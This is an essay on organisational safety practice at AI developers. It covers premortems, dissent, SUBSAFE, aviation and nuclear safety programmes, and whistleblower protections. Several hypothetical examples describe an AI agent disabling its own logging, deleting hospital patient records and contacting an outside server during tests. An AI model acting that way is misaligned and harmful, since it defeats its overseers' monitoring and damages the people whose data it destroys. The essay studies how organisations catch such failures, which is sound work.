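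The paper therefore doesn't show how many responsibility objectives teams met, or whether any team delayed or dropped a product because of one. It doesn't compare these teams with teams that had no workshop. Several of its authors also created or ran the programme, so their favourable impressions need independent confirmation.

The method seems well suited to countering ethical fading, because it makes a team talk about people it might otherwise never mention. Holding the discussion early also helps, because a plan is easier to change than a finished product. But the team may have forgotten the discussion a year later, when the launch date is close and people start making excuses. The opening step could also backfire, as a reminder of the company's mission could, if a busy team describes the good its model will do and then runs out of time to discuss the harms.

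### Premortems

A premortem takes less preparation. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007 as a way of finding weaknesses in a plan before carrying it out. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are listed. The leader uses the list to improve the plan.

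In the invented release meeting, the leader might say, "It is six months after the launch. We have withdrawn the agent, and a hospital is suing us. What happened?" An engineer who would not say "I think this launch is a mistake" can write that the agent switched off its logging and deleted patient records, and that nobody noticed for a week. Kroll and colleagues explain that the exercise makes it legitimate for people to voice reservations they would otherwise keep to themselves. Because people write alone, they also decide what to put down before hearing the boss's opinion.

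The evidence for premortems is limited, despite their popularity. Klein cited experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People who took an event as certain gave longer and more concrete explanations of it than people who were unsure whether it would happen, but the experiments did not establish that the explanations were correct. In 2010 Klein and two colleagues reported that people who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who criticised it in other ways, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident to begin with.

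A premortem can bring out a worry that somebody already has. It is less likely to help a team that has come to see three bad runs in 200 as normal, because nobody may think to write them down. Inviting one or two engineers from another team would reduce this problem. For the list of worries to affect what the team does, the leader should say before the meeting ends which items the team will investigate, who will do it and which of them could postpone the launch.

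### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a plan, whatever they believe. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which once appointed an official to argue against proposed saints. Managers like the role because they expect it to produce disagreement without a quarrel, but experiments suggest that people respond differently to assigned dissent than to real disagreement.

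Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that they believed came from other members of their group but that the researchers had written. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups another member argued for a high sum, supposedly either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same whichever reason was given, so any difference in participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about him.

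In an earlier study, a devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared an authentic dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned one, one whose real opinion differed, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The authentic dissenter did better than all three, judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere belief was apparently not enough when people knew that someone had assigned the role.

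In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth said that someone who truly holds a different view stimulates other people's thinking, but that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger can free others to speak even when the challenger is wrong. If a manager hears that two of five testers want to delay a launch, the manager should therefore invite those two to the meeting rather than ask a supporter of the launch to argue their side.

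A devil's advocate may still be better than no opposition. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer to finish but identified better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which members debate two opposing plans. Both methods rely on assigned disagreement, so this result does not contradict Nemeth's.

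### When the critic has a real job

Defenders of appointed critics can reply that these experiments tested people playing a role in a single discussion. A company can instead employ someone to find weak points in a safety argument. Kroll and colleagues say four things distinguish such a critic from a role player: independence, access to the relevant information, protection from retaliation, and influence over the decision. They warn that a critic who lacks these may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

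The reply is persuasive, because a critic who has spent a week reading the test logs may know something her colleagues don't. If she has found that the agent disabled its logging only when a task involved passwords, they have to address that finding whether or not a manager assigned her to look. She may also have started without an opinion and come to disagree sincerely. Nemeth's experiment kept the arguments the same, so it could not measure the value of new information.

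Kroll and colleagues suggest that such critics work on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One person makes a claim and gives evidence for it, another challenges it, and someone decides whether the challenge succeeds. They mention a study in which a sociologist was an especially valuable challenger, perhaps because an outsider questions assumptions that engineers share.

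However, they did not run a trial comparing empowered critics with devil's advocates. Influence probably matters most of the four, because Thiokol's engineers had knowledge and sincerity and their managers still overruled them.

### Hours, and how methods turn into rituals

These methods all cost little compared with training a large model. The table gives the estimated working time for a team of 12. The length of the password training comes from a study. The other lengths are assumptions: half a day for a workshop, 45 minutes for a premortem and half an hour for discussion with a critic or devil's advocate.

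| Method | Hours for 12 people | What it can plausibly change | How it becomes a ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against excuses | 18 | Vocabulary, and noticing one's own excuses | Staff repeat it every year and learn which answers pass the quiz. |
| Moral imagination workshop | About 50, plus the facilitators' preparation | Attention to outsiders, and what the team sees as its job | Teams write objectives so vague that no product could fail them. |
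| Premortem | 9 | Willingness to mention a doubt | The same risks appear each time, and the plan stays the same. |
| Devil's advocate | About 10, including 4 to prepare | Attention to weak assumptions | Everyone waits politely for the speech to end. |
| Independent critic | About 45, including a week of the critic's time | The information available to whoever decides | Managers pick someone agreeable, or ask for the review after fixing the date. |

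Kroll and colleagues use the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for safety paperwork that people complete for its own sake. A premortem can also become such a ritual. It may then be worse than not holding one, because the executive who approves the launch reads that the team has "completed a premortem" and assumes that somebody looked hard for problems.

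Managers can check whether a team still takes premortems seriously by looking at what the last five changed. If they changed nothing, the plans may all have been good, or the team may have stopped trying. To find out which, a manager can give the team an old plan that led to a near miss in another part of the company, without saying how it ended. A team that is still trying should find at least some of what went wrong.

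## Practices from nuclear power, aviation and naval engineering

Workshops and premortems depend on teams taking them seriously. Some hazardous industries rely less on goodwill, because a submarine can't go to sea and a pilot can't keep flying without passing certain checks. People who want AI companies to learn from these industries often cite four programmes: the US Navy's certification of submarines, teamwork training for flight crews, confidential reporting of aviation incidents, and peer inspection of nuclear plants. All four have good reputations, but the evidence that they work is uneven.

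### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what became known as high-reliability organisations. These run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than the difficulty of the work would suggest. The researchers chose the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they mainly watched people work because they didn't yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

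Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case because their crews were young and mostly inexperienced, while air traffic control and electric utilities rely on long training and stable teams. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, considered flight operations at sea the most extreme activity they had studied. They noted that half the officers left each year and that the working organisation had to rebuild itself about every 18 months.

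An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and its officers followed it in routine work. When things got busy or went wrong, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. A second person watched many of the tasks, and important information travelled through several channels at once, including telephones that needed no electricity and radios.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed such observations into five habits. Members of these organisations worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, keep in touch with front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises and let expertise outweigh rank. In one of their examples, a seaman on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His superiors diverted the airborne aircraft while the crew searched, and praised him in a ceremony the next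 day.

Roberts acknowledges that most of this research picks organisations because they are, or ought to be, reliable. That makes it hard to tell which habits matter. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 2% chance of a major accident every year, regardless of their habits. After ten years, about 82 of them will have had no major accident, and a researcher who visits only those 82 will find many admirable habits that had no effect on their safety records. Roberts and her colleagues also studied parts of larger organisations, such as the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Its owner, the utility PG&E, had a gas pipeline explode in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people.

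A better test compares units without choosing them for their results. In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed nurses in 125 units at 13 hospitals about habits like these. Units that scored higher reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. A unit that hid its errors would also have reported few, although nurses who worry about small failures would probably report more of them.

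### SUBSAFE and the power to stop a submarine

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress by the admiral in charge of the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety, describes the probable cause. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those joints were substandard, which implies more than 400 on the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room.

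Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface if water gets in. It leaves fires, weapons and the reactor to others. For everything it covers, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", such as a signed record of a weld and its test. Without that record, nobody can certify the work, even if it was done well.

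Three separate offices take part in the decision to certify a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance with the rules. A technical authority sets the standards and decides on any departure from them, so the programme manager cannot approve an exception to meet a deadline. A safety office audits the work. The programme manager presents the case for certification with the other two present, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The official who certifies the submarine must also discuss any dissenting opinions.

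The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA, the naval command that runs SUBSAFE, still cites this record. The record is impressive, but it makes the programme look somewhat more effective than it was, because only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. At that later rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony. Of those three, one sank after a battery fire and another after a collision, so only the loss of Thresher was clearly the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent.

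More direct evidence came in 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine reached the surface and returned to port. The Navy had certified it for such a situation, although one case can't show how an uncertified submarine would have fared.

The programme has also weakened at times. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that staff had grown complacent after years of success and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had by then set up the independent safety office, and it now requires staff to attend annual training, where they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Even signed records can be false. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, which cast steel for submarine hulls, admitted that she had falsified test results for decades. She suggested to investigators that she sometimes did this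 because she thought it was stupid to test steel at −100 degrees Fahrenheit (−73 degrees Celsius).

### Teamwork training for flight crews

On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, after circling while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain act. NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and United introduced one of the first courses in what became known as crew resource management. It teaches junior crew members to speak up and captains to ask for their views, and crews practise both in a simulator.

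Researchers usually judge this training at four levels: whether people like it, what they learn, whether they behave differently and whether the organisation has fewer accidents. The results get weaker towards the last level. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 evaluations in aviation, medicine and other fields, could not establish whether the training made organisations safer.

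The US Navy made the training compulsory for all its aviators, who must also demonstrate the skills once a year on a real or simulated flight. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) found that in about 83% of more than 51,000 survey responses, aviators agreed that the programme helped performance and safety. They responded about as positively to the rest of the survey, so they were less enthusiastic about the programme than that figure suggests. Many still believed they were as effective in an emergency as on a normal flight, though they recognised that other people weren't.

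O'Connor and colleagues then looked at 238 serious accidents involving fighters, other tactical aircraft and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. The accident rate didn't change detectably over those years. Teamwork failures contributed to 69% of the accidents, compared with 56% in an earlier analysis of accidents from 1990 to 1996.

These figures don't show that the training failed. The training had begun in the late 1980s, so the researchers were comparing years in which everybody had received it. The share of accidents that involve poor teamwork can also rise because other causes become rarer. If 56 of 100 accidents involve teamwork and better engines prevent 20 of the other 44, the teamwork share rises to 70% even though crews behave as before. A trial with an untrained group would show whether the training worked, but O'Connor and colleagues thought it unethical to withhold it.

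Hospitals have adopted similar courses, but the evidence for them is mixed. A 2014 meta-analysis by Angela O'Dea and colleagues found large effects on the knowledge and behaviour of acute-care staff but no firm evidence of an effect on patients. A 2016 meta-analysis of 129 studies of health-care team training, by Ashley Hughes and colleagues, found improvements at all four levels it measured, ranging from 0.37 to 0.89 standard deviations. Many of those studies had no control group, so the lower end of that range is probably the safer guide.

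### Reporting to a body that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Several weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, United had reported that incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said it hadn't known what to do with the information.

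The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So NASA, which has no power over them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report, and an analyst may call with questions. NASA then removes the names, adds the report to a public database and issues an alert if the danger is urgent.

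The FAA also agrees not to penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly, usually within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. In NBAA (2012), a trade association's report on the reporting system's millionth submission, the system's director said that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the system with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight.

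Pilots clearly trust the system. Annual reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and to more than 60,000 by 2012. The total has passed two million, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. It is much harder to say how many crashes the system has prevented. FAA officials give voluntary reporting some of the credit for the airlines' safety record, but better aircraft, radar and training also improved it. An evaluation by the FAA and NASA found that the process for sending alerts needed improvement.

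### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, persuaded American utilities that one badly run plant could ruin them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Its inspectors, who include experienced staff from other utilities, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and grade the plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives have learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer has used them to set premiums.

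Embarrassment in front of other executives wasn't always enough. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The institute then sent the utility's directors a damning assessment, and senior executives soon left. Peer inspection apparently worked better once the regulator had shown it would shut a plant down.

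American reactors had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Inspections by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably contributed to the decline. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators got better simulators, so nobody can isolate the effect of the inspections. Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which both the institute and the regulator had been inspecting for years, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure water.

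### Columbia and the 737 MAX

NASA reformed itself after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and created a new safety office at its headquarters. In January 2003, insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on 65 of the 79 earlier flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

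Engineers asked for photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, and managers refused. The board that investigated the accident found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. It also found that the safety staff depended for money on the programme they were supposed to check, so they were not independent even though earlier reforms had given NASA a safety office.

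NASA began studying SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in August 2002. According to Sullivan, forty Navy specialists spent the week of 13 January 2003 at the Kennedy Space Center for briefings on shuttle safety. Columbia launched from there on the 16th. After Columbia was lost, the investigators recommended a separate technical authority to control standards and waivers, much like the Navy's. NASA's managers evidently knew of a better arrangement before the accident but hadn't yet adopted it.

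Aviation has an excellent safety record, but two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had argued to regulators that similar software already worked well on a military tanker, as Kroll and colleagues report, but the tanker's version compared two sensors. Boeing hadn't told pilots about the differences, and the pilots of the first aircraft didn't know the software existed.

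Several of aviation's protections did produce warnings about the Boeing 737 MAX. Between the two crashes, American pilots sent NASA reports about the aircraft, and one captain complained that the flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had also delegated much of the original certification to Boeing employees, whose managers wanted the aircraft on the market quickly.

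The comparison with the tanker should worry AI developers, who often argue that a safeguard worked on the previous model. Even if it did, the conditions it worked under no longer apply.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better management could prevent such accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that they are to be expected in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows so quickly from the last that people have no time to work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open after the system sent the signal to close it. A light in the control room registered only the signal, so it indicated that the valve had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut the flow that was cooling it.

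Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make a system less safe, because they add parts that can interact. He also thought that complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central rules, and that an organisation couldn't do both. Roberts and her colleagues could answer that the carriers did both, by relying on rank in quiet periods and on expertise in busy ones.

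Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* counts the arsenal among the success stories because nobody has ever accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon. Sagan found a long series of near misses behind that record, which means that a perfect record may be partly due to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, which was probably a bear. His alarm set off the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

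Perrow's theory is hard to refute. If a complex system goes 30 years without an accident, a supporter can always say that one is still to come. Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow's work but argue that people usually knew of the danger before a disaster and that the organisation didn't act. Columbia and the 737 MAX fit that description, and better management could have prevented both disasters. But investigators who know the outcome will nearly always find somebody who had worried about the cause.

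*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety engineering, argues that backup systems are among the most expensive and least effective ways to make something safe, and that engineers should remove hazards or simplify the design instead. For example, they can shape two connectors differently so that nobody can plug in the wrong one. Similarly, an AI company could run its most dangerous tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet, so that it wouldn't need a filter to work perfectly. Some tests need a connection, but a team will probably ask for fewer connections if it has to justify each one.

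### Can a company install a safety culture?

The sociologist Susan Silbey criticised the idea of safety culture in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She objected to treating culture as a tool that managers can design and install. She argued that talk of safety culture directs attention to the attitudes of ordinary workers and away from the people who set budgets and deadlines. A company can then respond to an accident with a campaign about values while its executives keep rewarding haste.

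The psychologist James Reason (1997) argued that a company can engineer a safety culture from its components, because shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do. He didn't expect quick results, and thought the sudden conversions that follow a bad accident seldom last.

The four programmes support part of each argument. Each introduced practices, such as the signed record of a weld or the promise not to punish a pilot, without having to wait for people's values to change. But SUBSAFE and the reporting system also moved power away from the people with deadlines or the authority to punish. The office NASA created after Challenger didn't do this well enough, so Silbey's warning applies more to it than to SUBSAFE. Training and posters are easier for a company to copy than this shift in power, which would require taking decisions about exceptions away from the launch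 manager.

### How AI development differs

Submarine engineers know what a sound pipe joint looks like and how to test one, but nobody can yet specify what evidence would prove that a new model won't deceive its users or attack someone's computers. SUBSAFE-style certification of a model's overall behaviour would therefore give false confidence. It is better suited to the systems around the model, where an engineer can check whether a test cluster has an internet connection, whether logging is on and who holds the passwords. Several of the incidents at AI companies involved failures in basic controls like these.

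AI companies also work much faster. The Navy changed its SUBSAFE criterion 37 times in the first 11 years, while an AI company may change a model or its safeguards every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. The carriers were reliable despite rapid crew turnover, but their crews practised the same landings thousands of times. A team at an AI company can't practise with a model that doesn't exist yet, though it can rehearse shutting one down.

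AI companies get plenty of feedback on small failures but almost none on large ones. A developer whose agents complete 100,000 tasks a day can collect more examples of minor misbehaviour in a week than a nuclear plant could in decades, but nobody knows whether those examples predict a catastrophe. Rochlin defines a high-reliability organisation partly by its reluctance to learn its main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error will be the last trial. A company committed to iterative deployment doesn't meet that definition, which is close to what David Robinson meant when he called for nuclear-style care.

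Rivalry is another obstacle to sharing safety information between AI companies. Most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so an engineer who helped another plant wasn't helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and the details of an incident may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Airlines also compete, but they share safety information because a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI companies have begun sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

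Weak regulation may matter most. Nuclear inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and only the FAA could promise pilots that it wouldn't punish them. In the United States, no agency licenses frontier models. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its Attorney General can seek penalties, so a company's lawyers will probably read each report before filing. The 737 MAX shows that a regulator with strong legal powers can still leave too much of the checking to the company.

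### What a developer could copy

| Programme | What an AI company could copy now | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Written proof that a test environment is isolated before a dangerous test begins, and a technical authority outside the launch team that decides on every exception | Agreed tests of whether the model itself is safe, and a customer like the Navy that can refuse delivery |
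| Crew resource management | Simulated incidents and release meetings in which a junior engineer has bad news and the manager has to ask for it, repeated every year | Decades of accident recordings to build the exercises on, and firm evidence that the training reduces accidents |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reports to an outside organisation that removes names, and a promise not to discipline people for honest mistakes they report promptly | Legal immunity, and a national body that collects reports from every company |
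| Nuclear peer inspection | A two-week visit by experienced engineers from other developers, who report to the board | A regulator and an insurer that act on bad results, and enough trust between rivals |

The technical authority would cost little to create, but a company could easily make it as weak as NASA's safety office was. If the launch manager sets the authority's budget or decides its members' bonuses, the members will find reasons to approve the exceptions she requests. A company can check for this after six months by counting how many requests the authority refused and how many of those launches went ahead anyway.

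An AI company would need to be more careful about what it promises in a confidential reporting scheme. It can promise not to discipline an engineer who reports that she left a test cluster connected, but it can't stop a court from demanding her report. It should tell her this before she writes the report, since pilots trusted NASA's system partly because NASA had never broken its word. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, and legislators could offer staff stronger protection through a similar rule for those who report their own mistakes.

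Peer inspectors would need limits on what information they could take back to their own companies. They can find out whether a rival's engineers skip tests without seeing its training methods, and they could learn a good deal by watching people work for a few days. Companies could begin with the security of test environments, where they have the most to learn from one another's accidents and the fewest commercial secrets to lose.

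## Protecting objections and giving them force

A technical authority or a visiting inspector can act only on problems that somebody mentions. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch should wait because the AI agent disabled its own logging during tests. She may keep this to herself, speak up and damage her career, or speak up safely and watch the launch go ahead anyway. AI companies have done more to protect people who object than to ensure that their objections can change decisions.

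### Why employees keep quiet

In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees from several industries. Thirty-four of them had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common fear was that people would see them as troublemakers. About a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference.

Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting a mistake or contradicting the boss. In a 1996 study of hospital units, she expected the better-led units to make fewer medication errors, but they recorded more. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report errors.

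In 2017, Lance Frazier and four colleagues combined 136 samples and found that psychological safety correlated at about 0.5 with sharing information and about 0.6 with learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing mistakes. These correlations are strong for workplace research, but most of the data come from surveys in which the same people described both their team and their own behaviour.

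People who feel safe may still not speak up. In 2021 Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan found that psychological safety was more closely related to how often people withheld concerns, while believing they could influence decisions was more closely related to how often they spoke up. Staff may therefore raise fewer concerns over time if their manager thanks them for their honesty but never changes a launch date.

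In a field experiment, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) asked some leaders to seek criticism from their teams and others to share criticism they had already received. Only sharing still had an effect on psychological safety a year later. This suggests that a manager could open a release meeting by describing a warning she wrongly dismissed before the previous launch. The experiment didn't test whether this leads to safer decisions, and a team that has come to see a warning sign as normal will have no objection to voice, even if its members feel safe speaking up.

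### Agreements that bought silence

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, although he estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

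That July, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements also seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such disclosures. It published its whistleblowing policy in October.

Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to silence safety concerns. It can still offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause has to leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Being able to disclose it matters because, under OpenAI's old terms, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no criticism or was barred from voicing it.

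Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. An employee with $1 million in shares loses $100,000 if her public warning lowers their value by 10%. A company that pays staff in shares can't entirely remove this incentive, which is a reason to give them ways to object without going public.

### Whom the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts to silence them. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules.

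These larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report. They have to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. A manager therefore can't legally ignore a report, though she can still disagree with it.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It protects more kinds of people than the Californian law, but only if they report a breach.

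| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others |
| What they can report | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws |
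| Whom they can tell | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The company, a public authority and, under some conditions, the public |
| Main gap | Contractors, and most staff outside safety work | People who report a danger that breaks no rule |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk of an AI agent deleting one hospital's records would probably fall below that threshold. A product engineer who suspects a breach of the law can use California's general whistleblower statute instead, but she has much weaker protection if she reports something dangerous but legal. An engineer in San Francisco can also report to the European Commission's AI Office, which has accepted anonymous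 reports since November 2025, though she probably couldn't rely on a European court to reinstate her if she were fired.

Legal protection often comes too late to save a career. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases where a named employee had exposed the fraud, the employer had fired that person, pushed them out or changed their responsibilities. These employees had accused their companies of fraud, so the figure overstates the risk to an engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing.

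### The developers' own reporting policies

A company can promise more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) recorded developers' answers to a survey that November. OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy, Anthropic and xAI had unpublished ones, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published one.

The two public policies differ in what staff can report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report anything that might break a law or a company policy, or create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. It allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation for good-faith reports. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, rated the policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers.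 AIWI had advised OpenAI on improving the previous version, so it was partly judging its own suggestions.

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and AIWI described the company's policies for other misconduct as not yet public. At least one of the executives who receive reports doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the scaling policy. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly and to update its board every quarter. In March 2026 it announced that staff could ask informally whether something would count as a breach, which should help people who are worried but unsure.

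A channel for reporting breaches depends on the rules staff can cite. Until February 2026, an Anthropic employee who thought the company was training a model without adequate safeguards could report it as a broken promise. Under the present policy, the same training run may not break any promise, so an accurate report could fall outside the channel. A broader policy like OpenAI's avoids this problem, but its wording doesn't show how managers treat the people who use it. Staff will learn more about that from cases such as OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers.

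### Who can stop the work

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010, a crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well in the Gulf of Mexico was keeping oil and gas out. Pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have stayed at zero. Someone attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", but investigators later found no basis for this explanation. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, got the reading they hoped for and carried on. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people.

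The right to stop work didn't help because the crew had explained the warning away. A company can reduce this danger by deciding beforehand which results stop the work automatically. For example, a training run could halt whenever a model contacts an outside server, and restart only after somebody outside the team has accepted the team's explanation.

Companies can also make short pauses easy, for example by letting any engineer pause a test for one day. A false alarm would lose a day of work, while OpenAI's stop after the September incident lasted 11 days. Counting only lost time, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of preventing such a stop. The break-even point is lower in practice, because the 11-day stop affected several projects and an incident can also harm people outside the company.

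Senior leaders decide on launches and large training runs, and existing frameworks often leave it unclear who can veto those decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored 7 of the 12 developers at 10% or less on whether anyone can challenge management's decisions. OpenAI received one of the highest scores, 50%, because its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. The company's leaders may decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer mainly makes decisions or checks other people's.

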